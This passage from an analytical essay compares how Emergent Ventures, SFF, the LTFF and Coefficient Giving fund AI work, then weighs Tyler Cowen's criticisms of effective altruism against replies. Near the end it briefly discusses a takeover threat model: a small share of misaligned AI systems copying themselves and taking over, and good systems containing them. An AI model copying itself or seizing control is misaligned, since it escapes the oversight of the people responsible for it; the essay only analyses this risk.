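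The member replied that Cowen and Schmidt would give the money away regardless. Cowen hadn't limited the tranche to safety, but he hadn't excluded it either, so every grant to a safety researcher would leave less for someone making AI more powerful. The critic calmed down and apologised.

This was a good reason for safety researchers to apply, but a poor defence of the tranche, since it implied that some of the other grants might do harm. A better defence is that small grants to people far from the leading laboratories were unlikely to speed up frontier AI development much. That is probably right, though it fits poorly with a theory in which small grants to unknown people can have enormous effects.

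Funders that choose safety as their cause still face this problem. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that programmes for training AI safety researchers may supply the big laboratories with people who make AI more capable. A funder can select applicants for their intentions but can't control which jobs they take later.

### What EV and SFF fund in AI

EV now makes many AI grants without any special tranche. Three of its general cohorts from the past year give an idea of the mix:

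| Cohort | Entries | Concerning AI | Close to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th, December 2025 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| 56th, July 2026 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 58th, August 2026 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

That makes 16 of 36 entries, or 44%, but most are about using AI for something else. Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 50th cohort* includes a tool for diagnosing endometriosis, software for economists and a place to publish AI-generated science. Its *Emergent Ventures winners, 58th cohort* includes one winner who is using AI to study British regulation and another who is asking what happens "if an economist just lets AI run".

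The two entries closest to AI safety are both in Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 56th cohort*. An 18-year-old in Gothenburg is working on AI evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do or how they behave. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, in Brussels, have a project called Preparing Europe for Transformative AI. The descriptions are only a few words long, so other projects may involve safety work that isn't mentioned.

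Earlier and regional cohorts announced on Marginal Revolution look similar. *Emergent Ventures winners, 40th cohort* (2025) lists a high-school student in Singapore working on exoskeletons and AI. The 46th cohort includes a German project that uses language models to map the country's regulations, and another on AI and calendars. *Emergent Ventures Africa and the Caribbean, 7th cohort* (2025) lists a researcher from Trinidad and Tobago working on video compression, and *Emergent Ventures India, 18th cohort* (2026) lists a project to make eye disease easier to diagnose from ordinary photographs.

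EV sometimes funds work explicitly labeled as AI safety. According to an archive page on Marginal Revolution, its 34th cohort, in May 2024, had two such grants, one to a 16-year-old in Singapore. Other grants in the cohort supported a book on black holes, an Irish space law association and a campaign to allow apartment buildings with a single staircase.

SFF's 2025 round was far more concentrated. AI received 86% of the money, biosecurity a smaller share, and subjects such as fertility, longevity and forecasting only small amounts. This breakdown depends on one person's reading of the grantees' websites, and the AI percentage isn't directly comparable with EV's because EV doesn't publish amounts. The larger difference is that SFF's recommenders mostly treat AI as a danger to reduce, while most of EV's winners treat it as a tool.

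Coefficient's work outside AI is closer to Cowen's interests. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance & Growth* describes a fund for speeding up economic growth and scientific progress, which are also the subject of many EV grants. Coefficient chose those subjects by comparing causes, while EV came to fund them because applicants wanted to work on them and Cowen liked the applicants.

### Shared grantees

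None of the four funders appears to publish a list of grantees it shares with the others, and their records are hard to match. EV's announcements usually give a name, a place and a few words about the project, without mentioning other backers. EV mostly funds individuals while SFF funds organisations, so someone could win an EV grant at 18 and join an SFF-funded laboratory at 22 without their name appearing in both sets of records.

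In 2022, technicalities wrote that "a few EAs" had already won EV grants, but this doesn't show whether they also received money from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF or SFF. Petropoulos and Reddel's project resembles work that safety funders support, but that isn't evidence of a second grant.

The FTX Future Fund, another effective altruist donor, was independent of all four funders. It drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried until his exchange collapsed in November 2022. An EV winner with a Future Fund grant would show that Cowen and the Future Fund liked the same person, but would not be evidence about the judgement of the LTFF's managers or SFF's recommenders.

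Even a confirmed match could have several explanations. If EV backed a student in 2019 and the LTFF backed the same student in 2021, Cowen may have spotted the talent first and made the second grant possible, or the LTFF may have been about to find the student anyway. The two funders may also have wanted different things from the student. The grant dates and the student's own account of what each grant changed would help distinguish these possibilities.

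### Mowshowitz's ratings of EV and the LTFF

Zvi Mowshowitz, an SFF recommender, disagrees strongly with Cowen about AI and writes that the two get into "rhetorical arguments" all the time. Yet in his 2025 guide for donors, Mowshowitz recommends EV with high confidence and the LTFF with low confidence.

The ratings measure how sure Mowshowitz is that a donation would be wise. High confidence means he knows enough to call the organisation at least a good pick. Low confidence is still praise, since he left out most organisations.

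He likes EV because it decides quickly and applicants don't have to do much paperwork or make themselves look respectable. He also thinks developing talent is good even when the donor can't know where it will lead, as long as a lack of money is what's holding people back. He calls EV "an amazingly cost-efficient intervention", but tells readers that it is not about AI safety and rarely makes safety grants.

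His doubts about the LTFF mostly concerned its effects on applicants. He saw "at least a decent hit rate" in the list of past grants, but he couldn't tell whether the process favoured insiders, rewarded people for belonging to the effective altruist world or pushed them towards safe, standardised projects. He also wondered how much worse the marginal grant was than the average one, and whether some people took the money and did nothing. He thought the LTFF's managers probably didn't know either. He advised donors to choose the fund only if they also wanted to strengthen effective altruism's formal institutions.

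Mowshowitz rated his confidence in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund as high. The fund is a spin-off of the LTFF that supports only AI safety and scores applications in much the same way. Fellow recommenders had told him that its leader, Thomas Larsen, was good at judging projects. His low rating for the LTFF therefore can't be a rejection of cause-first funding or averaged scores. His ratings reflected trust in particular people and distrust of the institution around the LTFF.

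He also has personal reasons to like EV's approach. Anonymous donors support his writing with almost no conditions, and he believes having to justify oneself to funders damages good work. Most of his worries about the LTFF apply to EV too, since outsiders can't check its choices either.

His case for EV is hardest to reconcile with his views on training programmes. He gave talent development low priority when he directed SFF's money, partly because so many existing organisations needed funds, and he warns donors away from programmes that send people to the AI laboratories. EV doesn't ask its winners to avoid those laboratories. That hardly mattered when few of them worked on AI, but AI now features in more than four in ten entries in the three recent cohorts. A donor who shares his fears about AI could still support EV for its work in biology, history or housing, but would have to accept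 that some of the money will help people build more capable AI.

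## Cowen's criticisms of effective altruism, and the replies

Cowen admires effective altruism but rejects much of its philosophy. He explained why in an online talk for the University of St Andrews on 15 December 2022, about five weeks after FTX collapsed. The university's centre for ethics and public affairs announced the talk as "The Philosophy of Effective Altruism" (CEPPA 2022). In July, he had put several of the same arguments to William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading figure in the movement, in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

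### What he admires

Cowen began the talk by praising effective altruism. He said it attracts more talented young people than anything else he knows of, and that EV's smartest applicants keep turning out to have connections to it. He thinks this matters more than anything else about the movement.

EV's applicants are a skewed sample, though. Many of them probably find the programme through Cowen's blog, which effective altruists also read. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told Cowen in a 2018 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, that the blog had prompted him to switch to studying economics. Some of what Cowen notices may reflect the overlap between his readers and effective altruists.

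Cowen also likes the movement because he thinks traditional charity is "a train wreck" and welcomes anything that makes donors rethink it. He fully supports the malaria nets and pandemic preparations. Hartree reports in *Tyler on effective altruism (December 2022)* that, in the questions afterwards, Cowen praised the movement as a valuable package of truths, half-truths and productive mistakes.

### Impartiality and the alien invasion

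Effective altruists tend to hold that everyone's welfare counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. Cowen agrees that almost everyone is far too partial, so in practice a push towards impartiality is always right. But he denies that impartiality works as a universal principle.

Cowen gives the example of an alien invasion in which the aliens want to enslave or kill us and take our resources. Nearly everyone would fight for the humans without first calculating whether the aliens would be happier running the planet, and would fight even if they knew the aliens would be happier. Cowen considers this partiality an inescapable part of human psychology, and concludes that no moral theory can avoid it completely.

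Cowen told the St Andrews audience that MacAskill had no good answer to this case, though MacAskill did offer an answer. He gives some weight to a view on which an alien civilisation is as likely to be valuable as a human one, and some to a view that puts humans first. Together, these views favour the humans only to a degree, and he would not accept a 50% risk of destroying both species to improve the humans' chances. Cowen had said he would bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans, and a mild preference doesn't really explain that confidence.

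A more basic reply is that Cowen derives an "ought" from an "is". Even if people always take their own side, it doesn't follow that they are right to. Cowen could answer that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But people do sometimes act against their own group, so he would have to show that impartiality is impossible, not just hard.

The example also mixes partiality with self-defence. One reader of the transcript reversed the example by imagining that humans landed on another planet and could enslave its inhabitants. If loyalty to our own species were enough to decide the question, we would have no reason to hesitate.

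### The repugnant conclusion and the demon's bet

Cowen takes the same approach to a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares 200 billion people whose lives are as rich as Goethe's or Beethoven's with a vast population whose lives consist of a little muzak and some potatoes and are barely worth living. If a Goethe life is worth 1,000 units and a muzak life is worth 1, then more than 200 trillion muzak lives add up to a better world. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

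Cowen answers that the muzak lives aren't human lives as we understand them. He thinks we are comparing two species with no common unit of welfare, so the sum has no meaning, and all we can do is side with the beings we recognise as human. He says people should do much more for animals, but that here too, no calculation can weigh all human welfare against all animal welfare.

This answer requires a point at which people turn into another species, but lives could get worse one unit at a time, from 1,000 down to 1, and no single step looks like that point. MacAskill raised the same difficulty about the number of lives, asking whether the arithmetic is supposed to stop working at a thousand, a million or a billion. He added that every moral theory has to say when creating a new life is good, and that formal proofs show that every answer has very unintuitive implications. He finds the repugnant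 conclusion the least bad of these implications.

Cowen does better with a bet that he had already put to Sam Bankman-Fried. A demon offers to double the world with a probability of 51% and otherwise destroys it. The expected value is 1.02 worlds, so simple arithmetic favours accepting. Bankman-Fried accepted. MacAskill wanted much better odds, so Cowen offered him 90%, provided that they played 200 times:

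- The chance that anything survives is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.
- The expected value is 1.8²⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹ worlds.

Anyone who maximises expected value should therefore accept near-certain destruction. Cowen concludes that utilitarian reasoning works for mid-sized questions, such as rent control and tariffs, but fails for very large ones. MacAskill suspects a narrower fault in how expected value theory trades off probability against value. That would explain the problem with the bet without setting an arbitrary limit on scale, but it can't explain the repugnant conclusion, which involves no probabilities.

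Cowen's own argument in *Stubborn Attachments* also relies on very large sums of welfare, since he wants to maximise sustainable economic growth because of what it does for future generations. He told Wiblin in 2018 that he would count their welfare as fully as ours and add it up across people, within the limits of human rights. He could say that those generations will be recognisably human, so their welfare can be measured in the same unit as ours. His doubts about unlimited comparisons go back at least to 1996, when he published a paper on the repugnant conclusion that Hartree points to.

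### Decisions that nobody can fully explain

Effective altruists want moral decisions to be legible, so that others can see the reasons and reach the same result. Cowen thinks this is a good habit at the margin. But he argues that many important decisions involve some partiality and will never be legible.

The second step doesn't follow. ScotsCare, which MacAskill named as a favourite inefficient charity, has helped poor Scots in London since the early 17th century. Anyone can understand its purpose, even though that purpose is entirely partial.

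Cowen makes a better argument in his conversation with MacAskill, where he defends giving money to opera. He thinks a network of opera houses that keeps performing Mozart and Beethoven has a very high return. But no experiment could show what hearing *The Magic Flute* leads someone to do 30 years later, because culture works slowly and through many people at once.

MacAskill replied that a donor can still estimate an upper limit on the benefit of funding opera. The donor can assume that an extra production reaches a certain number of people and improves what they do with their lives by some optimistic percentage. If even that total looks small beside the alternatives, the donor has a reason to fund those instead. And if one more production makes no difference, opera probably has enough money already.

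MacAskill conceded part of the point, agreeing that a movement full of people with scientific and technical training tends to prefer technological fixes and to neglect institutions and culture. He also distinguished trying to do the most good from insisting on measuring it, and said that only critics equate the two. Cowen's argument works against funders who refuse to pay for anything they can't measure, but it doesn't excuse a funder from giving the reasons it does have.

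### How small risks add up

Cowen thinks a major nuclear war is very unlikely in any given year, but that over a thousand years such a war, or one with newer weapons, is quite likely. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a yearly chance of 0.1% becomes 63% over 1,000 years. Cowen expects the danger to grow as powerful weapons get cheaper and more people can afford them.

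Some effective altruists give great weight to a future in which trillions of people, or digital minds, live across the galaxy. Cowen thinks civilisation as we know it probably won't last 1,000 years, so he sees little point in planning for what it might do in 30,000. He compares such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny probability. He already held this view in 2018, when he told Wiblin that his most likely forecast was about 10 billion people lasting for centuries, "but not lasting for 50,000 years".

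The usual reply is that the risk may fall once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Technology can remove a danger permanently, and MacAskill suggested that early detection and germ-killing lights could do this for engineered pandemics. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for 200 years and then drops:

| Yearly risk after 200 years | Chance of lasting 30,000 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (no drop) | About 1 in 11 trillion |
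| 0.01% | 4% |
| 0.001% | 61% |
| 0.0001% | 79% |

A tenfold drop is not enough to make the far future likely, but a hundredfold drop is.

The philosopher David Thorstad, who discusses overestimates of existential risk in Bio(un)ethical's *#18 David Thorstad*, has studied how much depends on this assumption. With a constant annual risk of 0.1%, civilisation can expect to last about 1,000 more years, and removing all risk for the next century would add 100 years. If the annual risk instead falls to 0.0001% after 200 years, removing all risk for the next century would add about 86,000 years. People who think today's risk is high therefore most need to assume that it will fall, because a high constant risk leaves hardly any future to protect.

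Cowen's argument also has a gap, because he doesn't show that a nuclear war would cause a permanent collapse. He admits that it probably wouldn't kill everyone, and says only that he sees no obvious path to recovery. If humanity recovered from nine out of ten such wars, the yearly risk of a permanent collapse would be 0.01%, or about 10% over 1,000 years.

### FTX and the limits of forecasting

Cowen also cited FTX's collapse as a reason to distrust long-range predictions. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), he observed that hardly anyone connected with the FTX Future Fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself. He doubted that such people could predict dangers to humanity, which are more complex and more distant. He generally preferred to invest in "talent and good institutions".

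Forecasting whether AI will take over this century is a different task from noticing that a donor's company is about to fail. Professional investors in FTX missed the problem too, and people don't generally conclude from this that they know nothing about technology. The failure to foresee FTX's collapse is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it is little evidence about the size of any particular risk.

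FTX also doesn't support investing in talent as much as Cowen suggests. The people around the Future Fund misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried, a brilliant and ambitious young man, and EV has to judge people like him. FTX is better evidence for the value of good institutions, including some check on the person in charge.

### Nuclear war, China and AI

In December 2022 Cowen thought war was a larger danger than AI, and that Ukraine and Taiwan were the most likely causes of a nuclear war. He saw no obvious way to reduce those risks and doubted that effective altruists had anything special to add. If war is the main threat, he argued, existential risk is no longer the "central room" in the movement's house and becomes an ordinary foreign policy concern.

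But the next dollar is poorly spent on a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, even if it is the biggest one. Timing matters too. A nuclear risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over a decade. Some people in AI safety expect AI to match or exceed human abilities within about that time. If they are right and such systems have even a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, AI is the larger danger for the decade. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. These are guesses, but they come mostly from academics with no company to promote.

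Cowen could see the case for stopping AI if someone had a magic wand. But he thinks the United Nations is powerless and China will carry on, so the real choice is whether the United States or China comes first, and he wants the United States to go "full steam ahead". His argument assumes that whoever builds a very powerful system can control it, since coming first is otherwise no advantage.

His doubts about alignment make that assumption hard for him to defend. Suppose researchers align 97% of AI systems, a rate he would consider phenomenal. The other 3% could still copy themselves and take over, so safety depends on the least safe system. The chance that every system is safe is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, with ten independent systems and under 5% with a hundred.

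The argument leaves out that the 97 good systems could help detect and contain the three bad ones, particularly if the good ones had more computing power. And if a single failure is fatal, alignment research becomes more valuable, because a success rate of 99.99% would give a 99% chance that all hundred systems are safe. Racing would look worse, since it leaves less time for that research.

Cowen also suspects that people who obsess over alignment have made AI riskier by getting everyone to think about how it could do terrible things. He offered no evidence, and other critics disagree about whether the movement does too little or too much to restrain AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* (Veit, 2026), thinks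 the harm from its efforts to hold AI back will probably outweigh the good it did by fighting malaria and poverty.

### From the 2024 obituary to 2026

In May 2024 Cowen wrote in a Bloomberg column that the AI safety movement had died that month. The column also appeared in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He pointed to a Senate working group that favoured federal support for AI research, better products from the big companies, and record stock markets. His Marginal Revolution post about the column, *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024), includes the milder claim that safety work would continue but "AI safetyism" as an intellectual movement had peaked.

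Even the milder claim was wrong. Coefficient's spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold since then, and Alexander describes AI companies themselves suggesting that developers coordinate to slow down.

The argument from stock markets was weak from the start. Cowen has since challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that they have done so, and that they mostly advised buying. They expect AI to become extremely powerful, which is good for shares in companies such as Nvidia. They also see some chance that it kills everyone, but that has much less effect on what an investor should do.

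Cowen's view of how to make AI safe seems to have changed. In 2022 he thought alignment wouldn't work, because one failure could be enough to cause a disaster. In 2024 he wrote that the best way to build safe systems is to release them and improve them along the way, as people did with computers and the printing press. That works only if people can survive the failures, which he denied in his 97% argument.

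Cowen's view of international competition has stayed the same. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a March 2026 column listed by The Free Press, he argues that governments may want to slow AI down but America's enemies won't. A month earlier, he had told readers to watch what happens as AIs start writing their own code. If he expects progress that fast, he has less reason to dismiss short timelines.

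### "Demographics is destiny"

Cowen thinks that a movement comes to resemble its members, and that people should judge the "stupider version" of its ideas as well as the clever one. He compares effective altruism with libertarianism, which had sophisticated philosophers but became what its supporters made of it. American effective altruists are young, highly educated and mostly from the coasts, like many Democrats. He predicted that the movement would become a branch of Democratic thinking that makes philanthropy a little more global and effective, and that existential risk, which doesn't fit, would matter less to it.

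Cowen noticed that an effective altruist audience was shocked when he suggested that many of them should be social conservatives and learn from the Mormons. Afterwards a woman whispered to him that she was a social conservative and asked him not to tell anyone. MacAskill accepts that members tend to be very socially liberal, though economically moderate. Cowen asked him whether the movement would follow the Ford and Rockefeller foundations to the left. MacAskill expected it to stay roughly where it was, but said he could be persuaded otherwise if someone explained why those foundations had moved.

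So far the prediction about existential risk has failed. AI safety has received far more money. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complains that the public now knows the movement for saying that AI will kill us all, even though many members don't believe this. A few large donors can change where the money goes without changing what most members think, so spending is an imperfect test of an argument about demographics.

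The prediction about the Democrats is harder to judge. The Trump administration has come out against the movement. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, a post on the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, Jamil (2026) quotes the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and the accusation in a White House memo that the movement is "putting shrimp over families". Attacks like these could push members towards the Democrats.

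But the left isn't welcoming them. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in *The New Republic*, presents the movement as a justification for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's elite wanted to build. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), in *The Nation*, argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complains about. Cowen was right about who the members are, but they haven't yet become an ordinary part of Democratic politics.

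Cowen still appears to support effective altruism. The Mercatus Center lists his column *In Defense of Effective Altruism* among his latest work.

### Which objections would change a grant

Accepting Cowen's argument about the alien invasion wouldn't change any of the four funders' grants, and he supports the movement's global health work. His doubts about comparing species matter a little more, because a funder that divides its money between people and animals needs some way to weigh their welfare against each other. But he still thinks animals should get more than they do now.

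Giving no weight to the far future would mostly change a funder's reasons for making a grant. A 0.1% yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year, more than five times as many as lead poisoning causes. A funder could try to reduce that risk without counting anyone who isn't yet alive.

The argument about legibility supports leaving room for judgement in funding decisions, as EV does with its solo evaluator, but donors would still have to decide whose judgement to trust. The argument about demographics affects recruitment. A funder who took it seriously might pay for student groups at religious colleges, which would be sensible even if Cowen's forecast is wrong.

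Of Cowen's criticisms, his views on AI would change a funder's grants the most. A funder who accepted all of them would stop supporting campaigns for a global pause and would probably turn down most alignment research, including the work funded by Coefficient's record grant to Resolution. The case for these changes rests on a suspicion about alignment researchers and the assumption that one bad system can defeat all the good ones, which is little support for changes this large.
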